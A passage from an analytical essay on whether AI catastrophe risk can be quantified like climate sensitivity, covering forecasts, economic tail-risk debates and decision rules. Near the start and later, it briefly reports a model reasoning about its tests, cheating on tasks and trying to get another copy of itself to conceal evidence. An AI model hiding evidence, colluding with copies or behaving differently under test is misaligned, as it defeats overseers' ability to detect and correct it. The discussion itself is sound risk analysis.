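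A falling rate of misconduct is not necessarily good news either. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch it, because that suggests OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to hide them. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about the tests it was taking, and OpenAI reported incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence.

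Observing agents in ordinary use would avoid some of the problems of testing. But to rule out, with 95% confidence, a one-in-ten-million chance that a serious unsanctioned action causes a catastrophe, observers would need to record about 30 million such actions without one. At 100,000 such actions a year, that would take 300 years, and the count would have to restart whenever a new model behaved differently.

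## Whether AI risk can be quantified as climate sensitivity is

Climate sensitivity is one link in the chain from emissions to harm, whereas p(doom), the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, concerns the final outcome. The climate counterpart of p(doom) is the probability that climate change causes a catastrophe on the same scale. Nobody has measured that probability, and watching AI agents for 300 years to learn how likely an AI catastrophe is would not be practical.

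### The probability of a climate catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years is about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. He meant the figures to show the right order of magnitude and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the AI risk would be either about 11 times or about 900 times the climate risk.

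The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, doubts that anyone knows such risks even to the nearest order of magnitude. MichaelA also finds it unclear whether Ord's 1 in 10 for AI covers only systems that pursue their own goals, or also systems that make catastrophic mistakes while following instructions or that obey a malicious owner. The hundredfold gap between Ord's two figures reflects his personal judgement of both dangers, and even the smaller figure, for climate change, did not come from climate science.

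Ord divides the climate estimate into three steps: how much carbon people emit, how much warming it causes and how much damage the warming does. *The Precipice Revisited* reports good news about emissions and warming, but no similar progress on damage. The world is no longer heading for the highest of the standard emissions scenarios, and the IPCC has narrowed its range for climate sensitivity. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk from climate change came from that possibility. He points out that lower emissions reduced the risk itself, while the evidence on sensitivity showed that the risk had always been lower than people feared.

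The damage step can change the estimated risk substantially. If there is a 50% chance of more than 3°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 6°C, someone certain that only warming above 6°C would cause a catastrophe puts the risk at 1%. Someone who gives a 10% chance that warming above 3°C would be enough, and otherwise agrees, puts it at 5.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%). If better measurements of sensitivity then ruled out warming above 6°C, the first estimate would fall to zero, but the second would fall only to 5%.

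People disagree over the damage from climate change about as much as the two sides in the 2023 study disagreed over AI risk. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has put climate change's contribution to existential risk at roughly 1 in 10,000. The writer Mark Lynas said on its podcast that 3°C of warming has a 30 to 40% chance of causing global civilisation to collapse. If there is an even chance of 3°C, his figure makes collapse at least 15% likely. Critics dispute his reading of the research on crops, and civilisation might recover from a collapse. But even if only one collapse in ten were permanent, his figure would imply an existential risk 150 times the 80,000 Hours estimate.

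Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, describe climate damage as a case of "deep uncertainty", where nobody knows the probabilities, the exact chain of causes or even the range of possible outcomes. Researchers have made few estimates of the total impact of warming of 3°C or more. They can quantify some links in the causal chain, such as the chance that the four largest maize-growing regions lose more than a tenth of their production in a given year, which rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. They have no such figures for how likely failed harvests are to lead to wars, or wars to the collapse of states. Kemp and colleagues recommend studying these links with expert elicitation, maps of how one crisis sets off another, and models that economists built to understand the 2007–2008 financial crisis. They expect these methods to give only "rough probabilistic guides".

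"Climate Endgame" calls the usual definition of existential risk too ambiguous for scientific work and proposes thresholds such as the loss of 10% or 25% of the world's population together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a similar 10% threshold for AI, so forecasters could answer nearly the same question about climate change and AI.

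Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agree in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that scientists should study catastrophic climate scenarios, but think science and public debate already give them more prominence than Kemp's team admits. Kemp, Xu and colleagues answer in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting the high-emissions scenarios in an IPCC report is a poor measure of how well anyone has assessed catastrophic risk. They have a point, because a high-emissions scenario can include a lot of warming without any estimate of whether governments would survive it.

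### The dispute over economic damage

Economists disagree widely even about how much income would be lost to warming, which is easier to measure than the collapse of a civilisation. The IPCC's 2022 report on impacts compared estimates of how much smaller the world economy would be at each level of warming. Some came from statistical studies, which infer damage from the effects of past weather on output. Others came from structural models, which add up the effects on crops, health, energy use and other sectors. Most of the structural estimates for 4°C of warming were below 10% of GDP. In a 2015 statistical study, Marshall Burke and colleagues projected that unchecked warming would leave GDP about a quarter lower by 2100 than it would otherwise be.

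The IPCC gives a range for climate sensitivity, but the summary of its 2022 report gave no overall figure for how much warming will cost, citing the wide range of the estimates and the difficulty of comparing them. A commentary from the London School of Economics welcomed this as a belated admission that the current methods are not fit for purpose.

A retraction in December 2025 exposed the weakness of some of these estimates. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) had published a study in *Nature* of the economic damage from climate change. A forum of central banks and financial supervisors then used it to update the climate scenarios it provides to its members. After other researchers published two critiques, the three told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed and had corrected their data and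 method. *Nature* decided that the changes went beyond a correction, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), so they withdrew the paper and planned to submit a new version. Their amended estimate was smaller, Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reports. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that uncertainty about the true figure does not remove the threat.

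The critics could find these faults because the study had data and a method to check. Nobody can check a p(doom) given without either for that kind of error.

Even a sound model of lost income would be little help in judging the risk of catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues note that the economic models leave out the ways warming could lead to mass deaths, and the crises that one disaster can set off in another part of society. The results of a model that leaves out war, for example, cannot show that warming won't cause one.

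### What makes climate sensitivity measurable

Climate sensitivity has several advantages over the probability of an AI catastrophe. AI researchers may eventually gain some of these advantages but cannot gain all of them.

Climate sensitivity has a nearly fixed value that published estimates do not affect, whereas a published forecast of AI risk can change the risk because people react to it. Suppose the risk would be 20% if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough safety work to reduce the risk by half a point. Publishing 20% would then reduce the risk to 10% and make the forecast wrong. Publishing 13.3% would reduce it to 13.3%, so that forecast would be correct. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that a correct public forecast of this kind exists under fairly general conditions. But to find it, a forecaster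 must know how people will react, and nobody knows that for AI.

AI systems can also react to being tested. Their training text includes descriptions of safety tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the tests it was taking. A researcher who measures a system's behavior may therefore be measuring how it behaves when it detects a test.

One partial remedy is to fix the human response in advance, as the IPCC does with its emissions scenarios. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks this cannot work for AI. The reader argues that what happens without any effort to reduce the danger is fairly clear in climate research, because companies with no incentive to cut emissions have no reason to care about them. AI companies, however, try to make their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products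 that follow instructions. The reader concludes that this makes probabilities of AI catastrophe useless. That goes too far, because a forecaster can assume a particular set of laws and safety budgets instead of no effort, though she would still have to judge how well those measures work.

Climate scientists also start with equations, since physicists knew how a warm body radiates heat before anyone estimated climate sensitivity. Engineers know every arithmetic operation in a neural network, but no theory predicts from those operations what goals a trained system will pursue. Researchers may yet find one, but a theory of how governments and companies would behave in an AI crisis is further off, since economists still disagree about the cost of gradual warming after decades of collecting data on weather and economic output.

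Climate scientists can study the last ice age as a past instance of the response they want to measure, whereas forecasters can never have a past instance of human extinction. The risk of an unprecedented catastrophe can still sometimes be estimated, as it can for asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help astronomers calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide.

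Researchers could try to extrapolate from small AI accidents in the same way, but the result would depend heavily on how much rarer deadlier accidents are. Suppose accidents that kill at least ten people happen once a year. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident ten times rarer, one that kills eight billion people has a chance of about 1 in 800 million per year. The chance is about 1 in 18,000 if each increase makes an accident only three times rarer, and about 1 in 480 if each increase makes it half as likely. Researchers might eventually estimate the rate for small accidents from records. But that rate might not hold for the largest accidents. A large asteroid does its damage by the same physics as a small one, whereas an AI system able to overcome human resistance might cause harm in ways that no small accident had shown.

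Independent lines of evidence narrow the range for climate sensitivity because they all bear on the same number. The evidence on AI mostly concerns different steps toward catastrophe, such as what novices can do with AI or how often agents exceed their instructions, and multiplying the estimates for separate steps widens the range. Researchers could still combine evidence on a single step. For example, they could compare laboratory tests, records of ordinary use and studies of the network's internal workings to estimate how often a system would seek power without permission. If the three agreed, they would support one another much as the lines of climate evidence do.

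Finally, observations can contradict an estimate of climate sensitivity, but humanity's survival would not contradict a p(doom) of 1% or 30%, and after extinction nobody would be left to correct the estimate. The reasoning behind a p(doom) is easier to test. Someone who expects AI systems to hide misconduct whenever they can should predict different results for the next generation of models than someone who expects ordinary training to remove that tendency.

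### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too poorly supported to guide public policy. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nothing in the past is similar enough to AI extinction to serve as a reference class.
2. No theory exists from which anyone could calculate the probability.
3. Without a reference class or a theory, a forecast is a guess.
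4. Governments should not base costly policies on guesses.

"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" treats the lack of a reference class as a matter of degree. For a coin toss, past results are a highly reliable guide. For car accidents, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%, a difference insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder, but Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, argues that even these belong to reference classes. When Greece seemed close to leaving the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but a forecaster could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

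Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human extinction from AI is much further from anything in the historical record. People have tried to estimate its probability from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. They say none of these helps us determine whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

Their reply is convincing against using any single reference class for the whole risk, but Tetlock's approach is more promising for parts of it. There are many past cases of governments restricting a profitable technology after an accident, and of companies keeping or breaking voluntary promises. These cases are relevant to Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, about whether failures grow and whether people recover. They are only a partial guide, because none of those technologies worked against the people trying to restrict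 it.

On theory, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss attempts to predict how much computation human-level AI would need. Several assume that AI would need about as many computations as a human brain performs, and then make further assumptions about what that number is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimates, and point out that even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control the resulting AI. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that an estimate of risk must allow for the chance that the assessment itself is wrong. No model can calculate its own chance of being wrong, so part of any such estimate has to be a guess.

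Sherwood and colleagues faced the same limit, but they were widening ranges they had calculated from measurements, and no such range exists for AI catastrophe.

### Can judgement do without a model?

A forecast made with no reference class and no theory may still be more than a guess, because people sometimes forecast well without being able to explain how. Tetlock studied political forecasters for 20 years and found that some methods, such as combining varied information and guarding against common biases, improve accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this result for politics, but say that no training produces good forecasts where there is little evidence. Forecasters who can't explain their judgement need a record of success before others can trust it, and they argue that nobody can build such a record on events as rare as extinction.

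The blogger Scott Alexander argues that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to an event that can happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree. They say their objection is empirical and that better evidence could in theory answer it, although they don't expect that soon. They don't object to forecasts of existential risk as academic work, and think these may help companies and other private decision makers.

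Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to describe a weakly supported number. Narayanan and Kapoor, drawing on a paper by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, point out that two forecasts of 5% can deserve very different treatment. One may have good evidence behind it and a narrow range of reasonable opinion around it, while the other has neither. They think forecasts of AI catastrophe do badly on both counts. The IPCC addresses the same problem by rating confidence and likelihood separately. A forecaster could say "5%, with very low confidence", which would be more informative than 5% alone or no number.

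### Should the state use such a number?

The last step of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials must be able to explain a restriction, especially if it mainly burdens one group. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm the people and companies that use them. If a forecaster cannot justify her probability of catastrophe, officials cannot use it to justify the ban to those it harms.

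Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials can use the numbers well. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They suspect that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Officials who instead put the numbers into a cost-benefit calculation could reach extreme conclusions, because with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping all AI development.

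One reply is that governments cannot avoid relying on probabilities, because every choice implies one. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in 1926 that people's choices reveal their degrees of belief. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), for example, gives no probability of catastrophe, but advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks. That advice makes sense only if the danger is small, distant or hard to reduce now. The commentary judged it distant partly because AI progress seemed to be slowing, which later results contradicted. Without a stated probability, readers cannot easily tell how much the advice should change.

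However, we can infer less from choices than this reply suggests. Suppose a safety measure costs $100 billion and would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. If a government values each of eight billion lives at $1 million, the measure is worth its cost when the risk is above 1 in 8,000. A government that rejects it might believe the risk is lower than that. Or it might believe the measure would reduce the risk by only a thousandth, in which case even a 1% risk would not justify the cost. We can't tell which from the rejection alone. Millner and colleagues also found climate scientists whose choices didn't fit any single probability.

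Another reader of the essay objected that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but that is also a claim about the chance of an unprecedented event, and it has no more of a reference class than p(doom) does. They reject policies that make sense only if the risk is high, and the reader asked why they don't equally insist that a policy should still be beneficial if the risk turns out to be high.

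They answer such objections by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. Many people would accept this principle for bans and licences. It is a weaker argument against funding safety research or requiring companies to report accidents, which restrict freedom very little. It also doesn't entitle opponents of regulation to treat the risk as low, because if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, the same is true of 0.01%.

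### Three different claims

People who say that AI risk cannot be quantified may mean any of three things:

- no probability of AI catastrophe exists
- no precise probability is justified
- no such probability should guide the state

The claim that AI catastrophe has no probability is true if probability means a counted frequency, but the IPCC has no counted frequency for climate sensitivity either. A probability can also be a degree of belief, which exists as soon as someone holds it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny this, and denying it would be hard to reconcile with their agreement with Alexander.

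The evidence supports the claim that the probability of AI catastrophe can't be estimated precisely. Informed people's estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, and no measurement shows which is closest. A forecaster can give a range instead, but if an honest range runs from 0.1% to 20%, people who favour very different policies will all find a number in it that supports their view.

The precision of a risk estimate doesn't by itself determine whether a government should act on it. The IPCC declined to give a figure for the total economic cost of warming, yet governments kept their goal of holding warming well below 2°C. They could because scientists can measure temperature and estimate how emissions affect it, even though nobody has a reliable probability for the resulting harm. Someone could also accept a precise, well-supported probability of AI catastrophe and still object to a particular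 law because it would violate people's rights.

### Parts of AI risk that could get a range

AI policy might likewise rely on quantities in the middle of the chain. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasting milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They warn that a milestone can be easy to forecast and still mean little. For example, more than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question defines parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast, but think such exams don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

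| Part of AI risk | What could support a range | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How fast AI gains a particular ability | Repeated tests on successive models | Models outgrow the tests, and scores may not reflect real work |
| How much AI helps an attacker with a particular task | Randomised trials | High cost, and results that apply only to the models tested |
| How often agents take serious unsanctioned actions in stated conditions | Counts from tests and ordinary use | Systems may behave differently in tests |
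| How much damage AI adds to common crimes | Records of losses as criminals adopt AI | Poor data, and defenders who adapt |
| Whether people could contain a large failure | Responses to past disasters | No past hazard resisted containment by planning against people |
| Whether AI causes an existential catastrophe | Judgement about everything above | No past instance, and people who react to the forecast |

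Researchers can already produce ranges from data for AI's abilities, the help it gives attackers and the conduct of AI agents. The biology trial's range for how much AI helps novices is wide, but a larger trial would narrow it. Researchers could also produce ranges for damage from crime if companies and police forces kept better records. Historical cases might improve judgements about containment, although experts would still have to decide how far those cases apply. A range for existential catastrophe as a whole would mostly describe how much people disagree.

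Even for the measurable parts of AI risk, a range estimated for one model is out of date when the next model replaces it, which may take only months. Climate scientists, by contrast, could study the same planet for four decades and build on one another's results.

A closer counterpart to climate sensitivity would be a rate of response that stays the same from one model to the next. For example, researchers could measure how much the rate of serious unsanctioned actions changes each time the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles. If the change were similar across several generations of models from different companies, researchers could use it to predict the rate for future models, then test those predictions when the models are built. It might not stay similar, because companies change their training methods when they discover misconduct, and systems may become better at hiding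 it. A more immediate problem is that task length is hard to measure. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating.

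## Deciding without an agreed probability

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI long before anyone has measured such a rate. For some of those decisions, it doesn't matter whose estimate of the risk is right. Suppose a safety measure costs 1% of everything at stake and removes half the risk of losing it all. It pays only if half the risk is more than 1%, so the risk has to exceed 2%. An equally effective measure that costs 0.01% pays at any risk above 0.02%. In general, a measure is worth its cost, stated as a share of what is at stake, when

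cost < risk × share of the risk removed

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The researchers surveyed in 2024 gave a median of 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment. The events differ somewhat, but treating the estimates as three opinions about one risk shows where the disagreement matters.

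| Cost of halving the risk | Pays if the risk exceeds | At 0.38% | At 3% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3% | 6% | No | No | Yes |
| 6% | 12% | No | No | No |

The three estimates lead to different decisions only if the measure costs between 0.19% and 5% of what is at stake. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $1 million, the stake is $8 quadrillion. The cheapest measure in the table then costs $800 billion, and the 1% measure costs $80 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output. All three groups should support any measure that halves the risk for less than about $15 trillion.

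Few people, however, would believe that spending $800 billion could halve the risk. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the spending would be worthwhile only at a risk above 1%, and the superforecasters' estimate would no longer justify it. Disagreement about how well a measure works can therefore matter as much as disagreement about p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably raise the risk. If they are right, no estimate of the risk is high enough to justify restrictions.

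### Choosing when the estimates conflict

The next table gives the expected loss for three options, including the cost of the measure, as a percentage of everything at stake. Each measure again halves the risk.

| Risk | Do nothing | Measure costing 1% | Measure costing 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 4.5% (average of the three) | 4.5 | 3.2 | 5.2 |

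A government could average the estimates and choose the option with the smallest expected loss, which is the 1% measure. This takes every opinion into account and keeps the government's choices consistent with one another. But the result depends on whom the government asks and how it averages their estimates. The geometric mean of the three estimates is 2.3%, so a measure costing 1.5%, which is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 3%, is justified by the arithmetic mean but not by the geometric mean. Adding Yampolskiy's 99.99% raises the arithmetic mean to 28%.

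The government could keep the whole set of probabilities instead of averaging them, and judge each option by its worst expected loss. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a formal version of this rule in 1989. The rule suits people like the climate scientists whose choices Millner's team could not explain with any single probability. In the table, the worst case is always a risk of 10%, so the government would choose the 1% measure. If only the 3% measure were available, it would choose that over doing nothing.

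Under the worst-case rule, the most extreme estimate in the set determines the outcome. If the set includes an estimate of 99.99%, the rule would justify giving up almost half of everything at stake to halve the risk. Someone still has to decide which estimates are credible enough to include, which was the original dispute.

A milder version of the rule compares regrets, meaning how much worse an option turns out than the best alternative. If the choice is between the 3% measure and nothing, doing nothing is 2 points worse than the measure when the risk is 10%, while the measure is 2.8 points worse than doing nothing when the risk is 0.38%. Someone who wants to minimise the greatest regret would therefore reject the measure, even though the worst-case rule favours it.

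The precautionary principle does not require probabilities. Governments wrote a version of it into the United Nations climate convention of 1992, which provides that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. At the time, the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with no probability attached. Governments did not have to settle where in that range the true value lay, because even the lower end gave them some reason to act. The convention also called for cost-effective measures and set no binding limits on emissions, so governments had agreed only to the less expensive part of the decision and left the rest for later.

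The precautionary principle is a poor guide when both acting and waiting could be dangerous. Slowing AI might prevent a loss of control, but it might also delay cures or defences against other threats. Someone who applied the principle strictly to both dangers could neither slow AI nor let it continue at its current pace. A weaker version, under which uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, avoids this problem but doesn't indicate how much to spend.

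Policy analysts who work with deep uncertainty often look for an option that does tolerably well in every plausible scenario, even if it is not the best in any. If a government can tolerate an expected loss of at most 6%, only the 1% measure qualifies. This approach favours steps such as better security at AI companies, which would be useful whether the risk of extinction is 0.38% or 10%. However, the result depends on the limit the government sets, and at 5% none of the options qualifies. Choosing which scenarios are plausible also involves a rough judgement of probability, and a search for policies that are acceptable under every estimate may miss an expensive one that is needed.

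### Weitzman and Nordhaus on the upper tail

The choice of decision rule matters most when an enormous loss has a small probability. Climate sensitivity has a long upper tail because it is inversely proportional to the feedback parameter. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this tail could matter more to climate policy than the middle of the range.

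His figures came from 22 studies that the IPCC had cited in 2007. Their upper limits averaged about 7°C, which he took to mean a 5% chance of a higher sensitivity, and from the shape of their tails he put the chance of more than 10°C at about 1%. He then allowed for the carbon dioxide and methane that warming would release from thawing soils. If g is the share of the basic heat loss that amplifying feedbacks cancel, sensitivity is

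1.2 / (1 − g)

A sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a g of 0.83. Weitzman used an estimate that the released gases add 0.067 to g, which raises a sensitivity of 7°C to 11.5°C and one of 10°C to 22.6°C. He rounded these results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over about two centuries, if governments only slowly tightened their policies. He called the figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

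Weitzman's argument doesn't depend on exact figures. Researchers can learn the middle of a distribution from experience, but extreme outcomes are so rare that no realistic amount of data can establish their probability. In his model, this ignorance produces a fat tail, meaning that the probability of worse and worse outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. If people also dislike poverty strongly enough, the expected loss has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem. To get a usable answer, an economist has to limit how bad the worst outcome can be, and the answer depends heavily on that limit.

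One of his examples gives a sense of the problem. Suppose a catastrophe that ends all life has a probability of 0.5%, and economists count it as equivalent to living on a thousandth of normal consumption. If hardship is proportional to 1 divided by consumption, average hardship is

0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 1,000 ≈ 6

That risk is as bad as living on a sixth of normal consumption for certain, so people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to remove it. If economists instead count the catastrophe as living on a hundredth of normal consumption, the figure falls to 33%. Nobody can measure which assumption is right. Under the first, even the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the AI risk would justify giving up 79% of consumption, so a low estimate of the risk does not by itself prevent an extreme conclusion.

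William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, accepted that the choice of probability distribution is important, but his *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. One such condition is that the loss from extinction has no limit. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010) illustrated this with an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If the loss has no limit, they should pay however unlikely a collision is, even if the chance is one in a hundred billion billion. Societies do not behave like this, and Nordhaus saw no reason why they should.

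Whether the expected loss is finite depends on a race between probability and harm. Suppose that each time the level of consumption in a disaster is halved, the disaster becomes 2ᵏ times rarer and 2^(α − 1) times worse. A small k means a fat tail, and α measures how strongly people dislike poverty. Each further halving then multiplies the contribution to the expected loss by

2^(α − 1 − k)

If k is 3 and α is 2, the value Nordhaus uses in his climate model, each halving adds a quarter as much as the one before, so the total is finite. If α is 5 instead, each halving adds twice as much as the one before, and the total has no limit.

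Nordhaus estimated k from the largest falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. If k is 3, the tail dominates only when α is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because a country that collapsed in those years could still trade with others and receive aid from them, which would be impossible if the whole world collapsed.

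Nordhaus also disputed the temperatures, arguing that averaging the upper limits of several studies overstates the uncertainty, because independent studies should together be more precise than any one of them. In his example, where one group has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits gives a figure about 18 times higher than the limit from all the observations combined. He thought ice cores could also provide an upper limit on sensitivity. Temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over the past 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, treating the whole relationship as the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature should overstate sensitivity. This calculation gave about 11°C, and he suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C.

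Weitzman (2009) had answered some of these criticisms a year earlier in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He replied that climate scientists regard the 22 studies as different models, not as repeated observations from one model. Weitzman would still find the chance of exceeding 6.4°C disturbing even if Nordhaus were right and it were 2% instead of 5%. He also doubted that the past could limit the future so neatly, noting that carbon dioxide had stayed between about 180 and 280 parts per million for 800,000 years and had since reached 385.

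His strongest reply was that economists had chosen a damage formula that fitted small amounts of warming and extended it to large amounts, mostly because the formula was familiar. Other formulas fit small amounts of warming equally well and imply much deeper cuts in emissions. Kemp and colleagues found the same gap in knowledge 13 years later.

Later research favoured Nordhaus on climate sensitivity. Scientists combined lines of evidence instead of averaging their upper limits, which lowered the estimated chance of a sensitivity above 5°C to about 5%. Weitzman had estimated a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C, before he added the gases from thawing soils. His general point still holds for the parts of the problem where no such evidence exists.

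Nordhaus also objected that the dismal theorem describes a danger but includes no policies, and a policy is worth paying for only if it changes the outcome. This objection applies to any catastrophe. If nothing could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, their probability would be irrelevant to how much to spend on prevention. Similarly, a high estimate of AI risk doesn't justify a measure unless there is reason to think the measure would reduce the risk.

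Both economists briefly mentioned AI. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" among perhaps half a dozen possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, but felt that none was nearly as critical, and admitted that this might be little more than intuition. Nordhaus named "robotic enslavement" as an exotic possibility that deserved attention. By Weitzman's test, AI now looks like a strong candidate for a fat tail. He worried most about dangers for which people have little theory or experience, and less about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth.

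### Inferring safety from uncertainty

Weitzman thought economists could not in good conscience treat small, imprecise probabilities as zero. Scott Alexander accused Tyler Cowen of doing something similar with AI.

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. No one at the beginning of the printing press knew it would bring the scientific revolution and the wars of religion, yet he thinks anyone replaying history would keep it. He calls for "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as a distant possibility. He thinks people who dwell on extinction become too pessimistic because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that would hold a society together.

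Cowen recommends going ahead with AI, but he doesn't conclude that people should ignore safety. He supports alignment research and has funded some of it. He thinks the long period of relative calm that most living Americans have known will end anyway, so keeping things as they are is not an option. He also argues that AI could help with other existential risks, and that China might take the lead if the United States held back.

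In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses Cowen of arguing that the situation is completely uncertain and that it will therefore be fine. (MR is *Marginal Revolution*, Cowen's blog.) Alexander looks for a stronger version of the argument and considers three:

- Few things have ever threatened to kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence the estimate should stay low. Alexander replies that this depends on the reference class. A hundred major inventions have not killed everyone, but more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors.
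- Extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, so its share of the probability must be small. Alexander imagines a huge alien starship approaching the Earth. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want does not reduce the chance that they kill everyone to 1%, because the outcomes on the list need not be equally likely.
- A danger that nobody has proved should count as zero. Alexander compares this to early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when some doctors said that there was no evidence of transmission between people. Nobody had yet studied the question.

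Alexander gave a 33% chance of extinction from AI. He adds that someone with no information about a claim should give it 50%, so anyone with a lower figure must be relying on some argument and should state it. This rule has the same weakness as the list of alien motives. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have to give 50% each to extinction, extraordinary abundance and little change, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot total 150%. Climate scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to choose a prior that expressed ignorance.

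Alexander is right that Cowen cannot infer a low probability of extinction from "no one can foresee those futures", because then nobody can know that extinction is unlikely either. But much of Cowen's case is about what a slowdown would achieve, which is the other half of the break-even calculation, and Alexander's objection does not apply to that part. Someone who put extinction at 10% could still oppose a slowdown that would only give the lead to a less careful country.

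Cowen made this argument more explicit in a November 2023 Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives republished. He thinks AI is more likely to lower total existential risk than to raise it, because better science would help against pandemics and other dangers. He would therefore stop asking for people's p(doom) and ask what to do given that AI development will not stop, and his answer is to make AI safer.

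The claim that AI lowers the total risk is itself a forecast about an unprecedented technology. In the same column, Cowen concedes that there is no scientific way to measure whether total risk goes up or down, and says he will opt for more intelligence and science. That preference is reasonable, but radical agnosticism supports it no more than it supports Alexander's 33%. Even if nobody can stop AI, people may be able to influence how fast it develops and what precautions companies take.

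Cowen also asks why the danger does not show up in financial markets. Investors who expected disaster could bet on turmoil and falling share prices, yet few experienced traders do. Yglesias (2026) gives a plausible answer in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*. People who worry about AI believe that it will become immensely powerful and that this may lead to extinction. The first belief guides their investments, and they advised him to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, so share prices are weak evidence for choosing between a 0.38% risk and a 10% one.

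### What companies and regulators act on

AI developers have mostly avoided choosing between such estimates. American aviation regulators set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure, but AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level. People with very different p(doom)s can agree that a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided needs stronger safeguards.

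Capability thresholds can also work in a precautionary way. In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level, so it paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. The company did not first have to estimate how likely the model's abilities were to cause a disaster. As Murray and colleagues object, such a threshold doesn't show how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

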